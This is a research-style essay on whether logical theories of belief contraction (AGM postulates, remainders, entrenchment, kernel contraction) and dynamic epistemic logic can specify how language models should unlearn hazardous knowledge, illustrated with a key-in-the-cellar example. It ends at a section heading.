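# Can logical theories of forgetting specify the unlearning of hazardous knowledge in language models?

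## What it means to make a language model forget a compound fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, or is no longer influenced by certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the early interest to European privacy law, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. If a company has already trained a model on that data, the question is whether it can remove one person's share without discarding the model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, and developers and governments now also want to use unlearning to remove copyrighted material and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

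Logicians had been working for decades on the related problem of how someone should give up a belief that her other beliefs imply, while losing as little else as possible. One answer is the AGM theory of belief contraction, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Another comes from dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics about knowledge and the events that change it. The question is whether either theory can be used to define what it means to remove a dangerous capability from a language model without harming related benign knowledge.

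### Forget sets, retain sets and collateral loss

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, a vast collection of numbers, and Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly locate a single training example among them. Engineers therefore can't look up a fact and delete it. Instead, they use a forget set, which contains examples of what should go, and a retain set, which contains examples of what should stay. *LACUNA* (2026) treats both as collections of prompts paired with outputs and lists four requirements. The model's output on forget prompts should differ substantially from the old one, and the change should carry over to paraphrases of those prompts. Its output on retain prompts should stay much as it was. Unlearning should also cost less than retraining from scratch, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models, according to *Stress Testing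 Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

In principle, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set. Storage, privacy and access usually rule that out, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses general text plus texts close in subject to the forget set (benign academic writing, when the target is hazardous knowledge). Any such sample can miss collateral loss, which is the loss of knowledge that the model could have kept while still forgetting the target. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that a model can lose much of the safe knowledge nearest to the target while still scoring high on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), versions of a small Llama model seemed to forget and retain well under an existing test. Testing with a finer set of questions, running from the target out to distant topics, showed that they had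 forgotten too little of the target and too much of everything else.

A badly chosen forget set causes harm of its own. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found experimentally that an incomplete set left memorised material in place. An over-broad set did more damage to the rest of the model, and most of that damage came from examples the model had never learned.

### Two aims with one name

Some researchers want a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. *KUDA* (2026) formalizes this by requiring that, for each prompt and answer in the training data, the unlearned model give the answer about the same probability as a model retrained on everything except the forget set. Others want the model to lack certain knowledge, whatever its source. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) asks for updated parameters with which the model "no longer exhibits knowledge" of the forget set, and its definition does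 not compare the model with a retrained one.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call the first aim unlearning for privacy and the second unlearning for content regulation. They note that the knowledge to be removed for content regulation need not match any identified part of the training data. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, argue that most people with a reason to request unlearning cannot identify the training data behind the knowledge they want removed. A regulator who has never seen the training data can name a subject or a capability, but cannot list the documents.

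A method can easily meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose a diary and three letters all record where a key is. Retraining without the diary fully achieves the first aim, but the model can still learn the key's location from the letters. Bogen and colleagues give the real case of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce something very like him because its training data included people's own photographs of him. Conversely, a model that lacks a widely recorded fact may differ considerably from the retrained model, which would have learned the fact from another document.

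Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can yield the same model. Under the first aim, someone could therefore "unlearn" data without changing the model. They concluded that an auditable claim to have unlearned data can only be a claim about the algorithm used. Hazardous knowledge falls under the second aim, which concerns what the finished model can tell a user or work out. This aim is difficult too, because a model that refuses to answer may still contain the knowledge. Tan and Gong complain that the field has no principled way to distinguish erasure from suppression.

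### Specification and method

A specification states what counts as success, while a method is a way of trying to achieve it. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) builds this distinction into its definition of an unlearning algorithm, which consists of a mechanism for updating the model and a certificate that the mechanism has worked.

Where the aim is to undo the influence of data, the specification is short (match the retrained model), if expensive to check. Where the aim is to remove knowledge, it is much easier to find methods than specifications. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which is to adjust the parameters so as to make this sum as small as possible:

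average forget loss on the forget set + λ × average retain loss on the retain set

The first loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget examples, the second falls as it gets better at the retain examples, and λ sets the weight given to retention. The formula doesn't specify which facts belong in which set. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) concludes that how the forget data is constructed determines what anyone can expect a method to remove. Whoever compiles the examples in effect specifies what the model should forget and retain, usually without stating it explicitly.

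In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define the goal of unlearning. The updated system should neither exhibit nor retain the knowledge or behaviour that the forget examples demonstrate, and it should perform as well as before on unrelated tasks. This goal is sensible, but it depends heavily on what counts as "unrelated". The facts from which a target follows are certainly related to it, so it is unclear whether the system should keep them.

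### The key in the cellar

Take three statements:

- *p*: the key is in the blue box.
- *q*: the blue box is in the cellar.
- *r*: the key is in the cellar.

The letters *p*, *q* and *r* stand for atoms, statements that the logic does not break into smaller ones. Connectives build compounds from them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Nothing in the logic itself connects the three atoms, so we have to write the obvious link between them as a rule: (*p* ∧ *q*) → *r*.

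A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it cannot be false while they are all true. Logicians write Cn(*A*) for everything that follows from a set *A*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives three conditions on Cn: every member of *A* is in Cn(*A*), adding sentences to *A* never removes a consequence, and drawing consequences a second time yields nothing new. A belief set, written *K*, is a set that contains all its own consequences. No real person's beliefs form such a set, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read *K* as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought of it.

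Now suppose Anna believes *p*, *q* and the rule. Her belief set then contains *r*, as does every belief set that contains those three. Someone asks her to forget *r*, and she removes only that sentence from her list. It still follows from the three she kept, so she can work out where the key is in one step of reasoning.

Possible worlds show what her options are. Each world assigns true or false to every atom. Three atoms give eight worlds, and the rule excludes the one where *p* and *q* are true and *r* is false. Anna believes all three atoms, so the only world she considers possible is the one where all three are true. An agent knows what holds in every world she considers possible, so to stop knowing *r*, Anna has to count at least one of the four worlds where *r* is false as possible.

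| World she lets in | Starting beliefs she loses | Starting beliefs she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| *p* true, *q* false, *r* false | *q* | *p*, the rule |
| *p* false, *q* true, *r* false | *p* | *q*, the rule |
| *p* false, *q* false, *r* false | *p* and *q* | the rule |
| *p* true, *q* true, *r* false | the rule | *p*, *q* |

Every row keeps the original world. Anna ends up with no view about whether the key is in the cellar, which is different from believing it is somewhere else.

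The last row is a poor choice. If she gave up the rule, she would no longer understand that a thing inside a box goes where the box goes, which would hinder her every time she looked for anything. It makes sense to keep the rule. She must then give up *p* ∧ *q*, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, giving up a conjunction means giving up one of its parts or both. Giving up either part is enough, and the instruction "forget *r*" does not specify which.

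The choice between forgetting *p* and forgetting *q* can matter. If the spare fuses are also in the blue box, Anna forgets where they are if she forgets *q*, but not if she forgets *p*, and she can't work this out from *r* alone. The third row gives up more starting beliefs than necessary, since losing one of the two would have been enough. Yet Anna still knows there that *p* and *q* are either both true or both false, which she doesn't know in the first two rows. Which option loses the least therefore depends on how we measure loss. The AGM postulates, conditions that a reasonable contraction should meet, rule out some options but still leave more than one.

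Language models run into the same problem. In an example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know each one's parents. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes an ownership fact that remained inferable from two others. "Deep unlearning" means removing enough supporting facts to block such inferences. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) states more generally that successful unlearning may be impossible if training on the retain data alone would teach a model the forget data. An engineer creates this situation by putting *r* in the forget set and both *p* and *q* in the retain set, at least if the model can reason at all.

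*From Domains to Instances* (2026) proposes an ideal forget set that adds paraphrases and logical entailments carrying the same information as the original text. This set would include "the cellar is where the key is" but not *p* or *q*, because neither restates *r*.

### Why hazardous knowledge has this shape

For hazardous knowledge, *r* is a dangerous capability, and *p* and *q* are published, useful science. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that many biological risks require several pieces of information, and that no clear line separates information useful only for harm from the rest. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a school chemistry course, whose contents can be combined to derive things that no school would teach. Removing all of school chemistry to prevent this would remove far too much.

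American secrecy law addresses the same pattern. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association that the items do not reveal separately. Restricting the compilation while leaving the parts accessible works for documents, but it may not work for a model that holds the parts and can compile them on request.

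The parts of a compound fact are also used in other facts. In a toy example from Shumailov and colleagues, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer who wants no reasoning about tigers can delete that concept, but the concepts that define it remain, and deleting "striped" would also damage the concept of a zebra. Dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious misuse, appears to overlap in the same way. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the loss of benign scientific knowledge during unlearning to the vocabulary and reasoning that benign science shares with hazardous tasks.

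The cellar example is simplified in ways that make the logical approach look more effective than it is. Anna has only one route to *r*. If she also knew that the key hangs beside the boiler, and that the boiler is in the cellar, she could still infer *r* after forgetting *p*. Nobody has a complete list of the routes to a dangerous capability, and Barez and colleagues expect developers to redefine their targets repeatedly as new routes come to light. Users can also supply missing facts. If Anna forgets *p* but keeps *q*, a visitor who mentions that the key is in the blue box gives her *r* back. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and note that even perfect retraining doesn't protect against it. A capability is also often more than a sentence, since it may include practical skill, and whether a model's help is enough depends partly on what the user already knows.

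Lewis and colleagues offer one consideration for choosing between *p* and *q* that Anna's logic lacks. They say the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because it spares a malicious person the most work. That would favour removing the part that is hardest to find elsewhere. But they add that this part may be an innovation with broad applications, in which case it would also be among the most useful to keep.

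A specification for unlearning would have to state when a model counts as having forgotten something like *r*, and how to choose among the ways of forgetting it. AGM contraction and dynamic epistemic logic each do this for idealised agents. Formal results can settle what the two theories require and where they disagree, but whether those requirements make sense for a language model is an empirical question. The evidence comes from tests of how models handle changes of belief, experiments on facts with known logical links, experiments on hazardous knowledge, and what developers have done with the models they release. Nobody appears to have published a complete specification of unlearning in either theory, so much of the connection between the logic and the experiments is inference, which a reader may reasonably dispute.

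## Belief contraction in the AGM theory

Alchourrón and Makinson came to belief change from the study of legal codes, where repealing a rule achieves little if the remaining rules still imply it. Gärdenfors came to it from the logic of conditional sentences. Before the three collaborated, Gärdenfors had written down postulates for giving up a belief, while Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on a construction that keeps as much of a theory as possible without implying the unwanted sentence. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) generalised the construction and proved that it yields exactly the operations that satisfy the postulates.

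The AGM theory covers three kinds of change. Expansion adds a sentence φ and removes nothing, so the new belief set is *K* + φ = Cn(*K* ∪ {φ}). Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it. Contraction, written *K* ÷ φ, only removes sentences. Unlearning looks most like contraction, because a developer who wants to remove a fact from a model doesn't usually want to add its negation.

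### The postulates

In the table, φ and ψ stand for any sentences, ∈ means "belongs to", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∩ gives the elements two sets share. Cn(∅), the set of consequences of the empty set, contains only tautologies, such as *p* ∨ ¬*p*.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ÷ φ = Cn(*K* ÷ φ) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Inclusion | *K* ÷ φ ⊆ *K* | Contraction adds no beliefs. |
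| Vacuity | If φ ∉ *K*, then *K* ÷ φ = *K* | Giving up something one never believed changes nothing. |
| Success | If φ ∉ Cn(∅), then φ ∉ *K* ÷ φ | The target goes, unless it is a tautology. |
| Extensionality | If φ ↔ ψ ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ÷ φ = *K* ÷ ψ | Logically equivalent targets give the same result. |
| Recovery | *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ φ) + φ | Adding the target back restores every old belief. |
| Conjunctive overlap | (*K* ÷ φ) ∩ (*K* ÷ ψ) ⊆ *K* ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) | A belief that survives giving up φ, and also survives giving up ψ, survives giving up "φ and ψ". |
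| Conjunctive inclusion | If φ ∉ *K* ÷ (φ ∧ ψ), then *K* ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ *K* ÷ φ | If giving up "φ and ψ" costs the agent φ, she keeps nothing that she would have lost by giving up φ alone. |

The last two are the supplementary postulates, and the other six are the basic ones.

Some philosophers object to the inclusion postulate because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually stop believing something after learning something that contradicts it, and the new information arguably belongs in the resulting belief set. This objection has little force for unlearning, where the developer removes a fact that may well be true and gives the model no evidence against it. Critics of the success postulate point out that people hold some beliefs that nothing would make them give up. Logicians have devised shielded contraction for such cases. It leaves the belief set unchanged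 whenever the target is not on a list of retractable sentences. For example, Anna believes that the key is in the blue box (*p*), that the box is in the cellar (*q*) and that (*p* ∧ *q*) → *r*, where *r* means that the key is in the cellar. If she refused to give up any of these three beliefs, she could not forget *r*.

Without recovery, the basic postulates would barely limit what contraction removes. Anna could satisfy all the others by forgetting everything except the tautologies whenever someone asks her to forget a belief she holds. Her beliefs would still be closed under consequence, she would have added nothing, and the target would be gone however it was worded. If she never believed the target, she would change nothing. But she would violate recovery, because when someone later told her that the key is in the cellar, she would regain *r* and its consequences but not her belief about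 the blue box. Recovery is also the postulate that logicians dispute most.

### Remainders and selection

A remainder is a subset of *K* that does not imply the target φ, but would imply it if any other sentence of *K* were added. Logicians write *K* ⊥ φ for the set of all remainders.

A smaller example leaves out the rule about the cellar. Anna believes just *p* and *q*, so *K* = Cn({*p*, *q*}), and she has to give up *p* ∧ *q*. We can write each world as two digits, with *p* first and 1 for true, so 11 is the only world she considers possible at the start. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one, *K* contains eight: *p* ∧ *q*, *p*, *q*, *p* ↔ *q* ("*p* if and only if *q*"), *p* ∨ *q*, *p* → *q*, *q* → *p* and the tautology. Any two of *p*, *q* and *p* ↔ *q* together imply *p* ∧ *q*, so a remainder can contain at most one of them.

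| Worlds Anna considers possible | Strongest belief she keeps | What else she keeps, besides the tautology |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 10 | *p* | *p* ∨ *q*, *q* → *p* |
| 11, 01 | *q* | *p* ∨ *q*, *p* → *q* |
| 11, 00 | *p* ↔ *q* | *p* → *q*, *q* → *p* |

By the standard of remainders, Anna's losses in all three rows are equally small, because in each row she cannot take back even one lost sentence without also getting *p* ∧ *q* back. Most people would still say that she loses more in the last row, where she knows only that *p* and *q* are either both true or both false.

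There are three remainders because *p* ∧ *q* is false in three worlds, and each remainder allows exactly one of them. An agent who knows *n* atoms considers only one of the 2ⁿ worlds possible. The conjunction of the atoms is false in every other world, so contracting by it gives 2ⁿ − 1 remainders, which is 7 for three atoms and 1,023 for ten. Only ten of those 1,023 keep nine of the ten atoms. One keeps none of the atoms, just the belief that they are all true or all false. Counting sentences doesn't distinguish the good remainders from the bad ones, since each keeps exactly half of *K*, up to logical equivalence.

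An agent who insisted on losing as little as possible would settle on a single remainder. Logicians call this maxichoice contraction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it as unrealistic. One can see the difficulty in Anna's case, since she may have no reason to prefer *p* to *q*. The 1985 paper lets her hedge. A selection function γ picks out the best remainders, at least one whenever there are any, and she keeps what all of them have in common:

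*K* ÷ φ = ⋂ γ(*K* ⊥ φ)

This is partial meet contraction. If Anna selects both the remainder that keeps *p* and the one that keeps *q*, she considers the worlds 11, 10 and 01 possible and still believes that at least one of *p* and *q* is true (*p* ∨ *q*). If she selects all three remainders, she keeps only tautologies. This extreme case is called full meet contraction. Three remainders allow seven selections, and here each gives a different result. If the target is a tautology, there are no remainders and *K* stays the same.

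### Why the construction matches the postulates

An operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies the six basic postulates. *Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2026) writes out the theorems of the 1985 paper for Isabelle, proof assistant software that checks every step. This version makes the central argument easy to follow.

Most of the postulates are easy to verify for a partial meet contraction, but recovery needs a short proof. Let *B* be a remainder for the target φ, let ψ be any sentence in *K*, and suppose that *B* does not contain φ → ψ. Because *B* is as large as it can be, adding φ → ψ would make it imply φ, so *B* already implies (φ → ψ) → φ. But that sentence is logically equivalent to φ, which no remainder implies. Every remainder therefore contains φ → ψ for every ψ in *K*. Any intersection of remainders does too, so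 adding φ to it restores all the old beliefs.

The other direction starts from an operation that satisfies the postulates and finds a selection function that produces it. The function selects every remainder that contains *K* ÷ φ, so the intersection of these remainders contains all the beliefs that the operation keeps. If the operation drops a belief ψ, then by recovery φ → ψ is still in *K* ÷ φ. If adding ψ → φ to *K* ÷ φ were enough to imply φ, then by propositional logic *K* ÷ φ would already imply ψ, which it does not. So some remainder contains both *K* ÷ φ and ψ → φ. That remainder cannot contain ψ, or it would imply φ, so ψ is not in the intersection.

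The theorem is useful for specifying unlearning in AGM terms. If someone objects to every result that partial meet contraction allows in some case, they must reject at least one of the six postulates, and others can ask them which one.

Fouillard and colleagues also prove that if *K* contains φ ∧ ψ, the remainders for the conjunction are exactly the remainders for φ together with those for ψ. As they put it, "we only need to remove one side". In the two-atom example, forgetting *p* means allowing the valuation 01 or 00, and forgetting *q* means allowing 10 or 00. Together, these give the three rows of the table.

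### Entrenchment

The basic postulates permit erratic choices. Suppose Anna also believes a third atom *s*. She might give up *p* and keep *q* when told to forget *p* ∧ *q*, yet give up *q* and keep *p* when told to forget *p* ∧ *q* ∧ *s*. The supplementary postulates exclude this reversal. A second theorem in the 1985 paper shows that an operation satisfies all eight postulates exactly when the selection function always takes the best remainders according to a transitive preference relation.

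Adam Grove's equivalent model from 1988 arranges all worlds in nested spheres around the ones the agent considers possible, with more plausible worlds nearer the centre. To give up a belief, she also counts as possible the nearest worlds where it is false. The nearest worlds where *p* ∧ *q* is false must be the nearest ones where *p* is false, the nearest ones where *q* is false, or both groups together. So an agent who follows all eight postulates and gives up *p* ∧ *q* is left with the beliefs she would have kept after giving up *p*, those she would have kept after giving up *q*, or only those she would have kept in both cases.

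Gärdenfors expressed the same preferences as an ordering of sentences, which he called epistemic entrenchment. We write φ ≤ ψ when φ is at most as entrenched as ψ, and φ < ψ when it is less entrenched. The ordering has to meet five conditions:

- Transitivity: if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ.
- Dominance: if φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ, since nobody can give up ψ and keep φ.
- Conjunctiveness: φ ≤ φ ∧ ψ or ψ ≤ φ ∧ ψ. Together with dominance, this makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.
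- Minimality: if *K* is consistent, the sentences outside *K* are the ones at the very bottom.
- Maximality: only tautologies are at the very top.

The ordering then determines the contraction. If the target φ is a tautology, nothing changes. Otherwise, the agent keeps a belief ψ if and only if φ < φ ∨ ψ. Since φ ∨ ψ is false only where φ and ψ are both false, this condition means that ψ is still true in all the nearest worlds where φ is false.

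If *p* is less entrenched than *q*, then *p* ∧ *q* is only as entrenched as *p*. When Anna is told to give up the conjunction, she keeps *q* and loses *p*. If the two are equally entrenched, she loses both, although the instruction required her to lose only one. This effect grows with the number of atoms. Mukesh Dalal's well-known ordering measures the distance between worlds by the number of atoms on which they differ. If an agent knows ten atoms and is told to give up their conjunction, the ten worlds in which exactly one atom is false are equally near. She now counts all ten as possible, so she no longer knows any of the atoms, only that at most one of them is false.

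The source of the ordering therefore matters a great deal. Gärdenfors proposed that people should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so laws of nature should generally be kept over single facts. For Anna, this favours keeping the rule, and also *q*, which she needs to find the spare fuses, so she would give up *p*.

This is sensible advice for someone who wants to go on understanding the world. Removing hazardous knowledge also requires considering how dangerous each belief is, which can conflict with that advice. The hard-to-find innovation with broad applications that worried Lewis and colleagues would be near the top of Gärdenfors's ordering, yet it might be what a developer most wants to remove. The five conditions allow both orderings that keep it and orderings that give it up.

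Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of how to implement belief change, complain that the theory requires preferences but offers limited guidance on obtaining them from users, data or experts. Straccia and Casini (2024), in *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures*, propose starting from a probability distribution over worlds. An improbable formula is surprising and so carries much information, and the agent should change her beliefs so that they carry the least surprise. Straccia and Casini prove that every operation satisfying the AGM postulates can be represented this way. The framework is therefore very general, but it excludes nothing that AGM allowed, and somebody still has to supply the probabilities.

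Their approach does give a way to measure how much information a contraction loses. If all worlds are equally likely, a consistent formula carries as many bits of information as there are atoms, minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of worlds where it is true. Anna's belief in *p* ∧ *q* carries two bits, and each of her three remainders carries one. With ten atoms, the starting beliefs carry ten bits and each of the 1,023 remainders carries nine. By this measure, forgetting one of ten facts loses as much information as forgetting all ten while still believing that they are either all true or all false. Avoiding this result, which a developer would surely find absurd, requires probabilities or an ordering that treats some worlds differently from others.

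### Belief bases and kernels

A belief set contains many sentences that nobody cares about. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but she has no reason to keep the second if she gives up the first. A belief base lists only the beliefs that a person holds independently, and her other beliefs follow from those.

Two people can agree on everything and still have different belief bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe, who separately believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Abe and Bob therefore agree on every question about the party and Ms Smith. But if both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy,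 Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. If knowledge in language models has anything like this structure, two models could pass the same tests before a fact is removed and still respond differently to its removal.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a way to contract a belief base by removing sentences from every argument for the target. Each argument is a kernel, a subset of the base that implies the target but would no longer imply it if any sentence were taken out. The agent finds every kernel, uses a rule called an incision function to choose at least one sentence to remove from each, and keeps the rest of the base.

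Anna's base is {*p*, *q*, (*p* ∧ *q*) → *r*} and her target is *r*. Deriving *r* requires all three sentences, so the only kernel is the whole base. Removing any one sentence blocks the derivation, so there are three minimal cuts.

If we contract the corresponding belief set by *r* instead, we get a fourth remainder, from the world where *p*, *q* and *r* are all false. It depends on the belief that *p* and *q* are either both true or both false, which Anna never held for its own sake and which is not in her base. When we contract the base, giving up both *p* and *q* counts as giving up more than she had to.

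Several routes to the target make the cuts more interesting. Say that Anna also believes *s*, that the key is always in the same room as the blue box, and the matching rule (*s* ∧ *q*) → *r*. There are now two kernels:

- {*p*, *q*, (*p* ∧ *q*) → *r*}
- {*s*, *q*, (*s* ∧ *q*) → *r*}

Removing *q* breaks both kernels. Otherwise she has to remove one of the other two sentences from each kernel, which she can do in four ways, so there are five minimal cuts. Removing *q* alone deletes the fewest sentences, but she would then lose her belief about the fuses. Experimenters working on deep unlearning have searched language models for minimal sets of this kind.

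Kernel contraction can also remove more than necessary. Anna could choose *q* from the first kernel and *s* from the second and remove both, although removing *q* alone would have been enough. Partial meet contraction, which also works on bases, never gives this result. Every partial meet contraction of a base is a kernel contraction, but not the other way round.

### One part, every part, or the disjunction

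The instruction "forget *p* and *q*" is ambiguous. It may mean that Anna should stop believing the conjunction *p* ∧ *q*, which she can do by giving up just one of the two beliefs. It may also mean that she should stop believing each of them, which logicians call package contraction by the set {*p*, *q*}. Contracting by the disjunction *p* ∨ *q* is stricter still, because she must also stop believing that at least one of them is true. If she starts from the single world 11, the three instructions require her to let in different worlds.

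| Target | What Anna must stop believing | Worlds she must let in | Most she can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* ∧ *q* | that both are true | at least one of 10, 01 and 00 | *p*, or *q*, or *p* ↔ *q* |
| {*p*, *q*} | *p*, and also *q* | 00, or both 10 and 01 | *p* ↔ *q*, or *p* ∨ *q* |
| *p* ∨ *q* | that at least one is true | 00 | *p* ↔ *q* |

If *p* and *q* are two ingredients of a dangerous recipe, a policy against a model holding the complete recipe is contraction by the conjunction, and a policy against it holding either ingredient is contraction by the set. Contraction by the disjunction fits neither policy and would make sense only if merely knowing that one of two approaches works were dangerous.

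Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, explain why contraction by a set needs a theory of its own. Giving up the elements one after another doesn't work, because the result can depend on the order and there seems to be no principled way to choose one. Contracting by the disjunction does remove both elements, but it is too drastic, since a person can stop believing *p* and stop believing *q* while still believing that at least one of them is true. André Fuhrmann had already observed that no other combination of *p* and *q* by logical connectives does the job either. Chandler and Booth favour an "intersective" definition, under which the agent keeps exactly what she would have kept in each of the separate contractions:

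*K* ÷ {φ, ψ} = (*K* ÷ φ) ∩ (*K* ÷ ψ)

They prove that if the separate contractions satisfy the six basic postulates, the combined one satisfies natural generalisations of them.

The losses can still be larger than expected. In one of their examples, someone believes that Alfred and Barry are both guilty, and would suspend judgement on everything about the case if she gave up that joint belief. If she gives up only her belief in Barry's guilt, she also loses her belief in Alfred's, but she still thinks that if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred. If she gives up both beliefs at once, she loses that conditional as well. So a developer who finds that removing one fact has already removed another can't assume that adding the second to the target will remove nothing else.

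The way the targets are listed also matters. Suppose an agent believes *p* and has no view on *q*. She doesn't believe *p* ∧ *q*, so contracting by {*p* ∧ *q*} changes nothing, but contracting by {*p* ∧ *q*, *p*} makes her give up *p*. Yet the two sets have the same logical consequences, because *p* follows from *p* ∧ *q*. If we treat a forget set as a package of this kind, two logically equivalent forget sets can require different amounts of forgetting.

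Losing every ingredient may not protect against hints. Anna can satisfy the stricter policy by letting in only the world 00. She then knows neither *p* nor *q*, but she still believes that they are either both true or both false, so a visitor who mentions one gives her both. With ten ingredients, one hint could restore the other nine. If she lets in 10 and 01 instead, learning *p* doesn't tell her whether *q* is true. Both outcomes satisfy the success condition for the set, so a specification that aims to withstand hints would have to constrain the ordering of worlds as well as the target.

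### What a computer can work out

With finitely many atoms, propositional logic has only finitely many sentences that are not equivalent to one another. A computer could in principle store the result of every contraction in a table, so contraction is trivially computable, but it can still take a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and implementers of large systems often resort to approximations that can break the theory's guarantees.

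Richer logics have infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, for instance because they can express what will be true tomorrow and on every day after that. Klumpp and Ribeiro call such logics non-finitary. In *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024), they proved that in a broad class of these logics, any belief set with infinitely many non-equivalent sentences has contractions that satisfy all eight postulates but that no computer program can carry out. Restricting the belief sets an agent may have does not remove these uncomputable contractions, unless each remaining belief set has only finitely many distinguishable beliefs.

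The proof is a counting argument. In the sequence *x* ≠ 0, *x* ≠ 1, *x* ≠ 2 and so on, no two sentences are equivalent, but the disjunction of any two is a tautology, because *x* cannot equal two different numbers. Klumpp and Ribeiro show that every belief set of the infinite kind contains an infinite family of sentences with these properties, and that each way of ranking the family turns a given contraction into a different one that still satisfies the postulates. There are uncountably many rankings but only countably many programs, so almost all of these contractions cannot be computed by any program.

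This does not rule out contractions that a computer can perform, and a developer needs only one. Klumpp and Ribeiro found a large class of them for linear temporal logic, which engineers use to verify software and hardware. This logic describes events along an endless timeline. They represent the agent's beliefs, and her preferences among possible timelines, with Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences.

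The preferences must satisfy two conditions. First, for every target that is not a tautology, the timelines where the target is false must include at least one that is most plausible among them. If these timelines became more and more plausible without end, the agent would have no best one to let in, and the contraction could fail to remove the target. Second, if neither of two timelines is preferred to the other, both must compare in the same way with all the rest. Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constructive Preference Relations*, proved that an algorithm can check the second condition for preferences given by an automaton, but that no algorithm can check the first in general. They therefore construct families of preferences that satisfy both conditions by design, partly by extending distance measures such as Dalal's to infinite timelines. A developer working in such a logic would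 be safer taking preferences from one of these families than writing new ones and trying to verify afterwards that the contraction always removes the target.

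## Forgetting whether a complex proposition holds, in dynamic epistemic logic

AGM contraction needs someone to supply an ordering of worlds or beliefs. Dynamic epistemic logic can define forgetting without one. Logicians in this field describe an agent's knowledge by the set of worlds she considers possible, and an event by how it changes that set. They have mostly studied events that add information. When someone truthfully announces *p* in public, every listener discards the worlds where *p* is false, and only one state of knowledge can result.

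Going backwards is harder because many different states of knowledge become the same one after a given announcement, as van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*. Anna, for example, knows that the key is in the blue box (*p*) and that the blue box is in the cellar (*q*). If she learned this when a friend announced *p* ∧ *q*, she may have known *p* beforehand, or *q*, or neither. A definition of forgetting has to pick one of these earlier states or leave the choice open.

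### Forgetting one atom

Forgetting a single atom requires no choices. Su, Sattar and colleagues (2009), in *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, trace the basic operation to George Boole, who described it in 1854. Forgetting *p* in a formula means writing the formula twice, once with "true" in place of *p* and once with "false", and joining the two versions with "or". For example, forgetting *p* in (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (¬*p* ∨ *r*) gives *q* ∨ *r*. The result is always the strongest consequence of the original formula that doesn't depend on *p*. For Anna's *p* ∧ *q*, it is *q*.

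Boole's operation changes a formula. In *Introspective Forgetting* (2009), Hans van Ditmarsch, Andreas Herzig, Jérôme Lang and Pierre Marquis turned it into an event that changes what an agent knows. Forgetting *p* replaces each world the agent considers possible with two versions, one where *p* is true and one where it is false, and leaves every other atom unchanged. We can again write worlds as two digits, with *p* first. Anna initially considers only 11 possible, and after forgetting *p* she considers both 11 and 01 possible. She still knows *q*, and she knows that she doesn't know *p*, which is why the title calls the forgetting introspective.

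Someone must choose which atom to forget before this operator can handle *p* ∧ *q*. Su and colleagues mention a treatment by Chitta Baral and Yan Zhang that applies to any formula φ, but it stipulates that the agent afterwards knows neither φ nor ¬φ. This defines the goal but leaves largely open what other knowledge she should lose.

### Why knowledge gets no plausibility ordering

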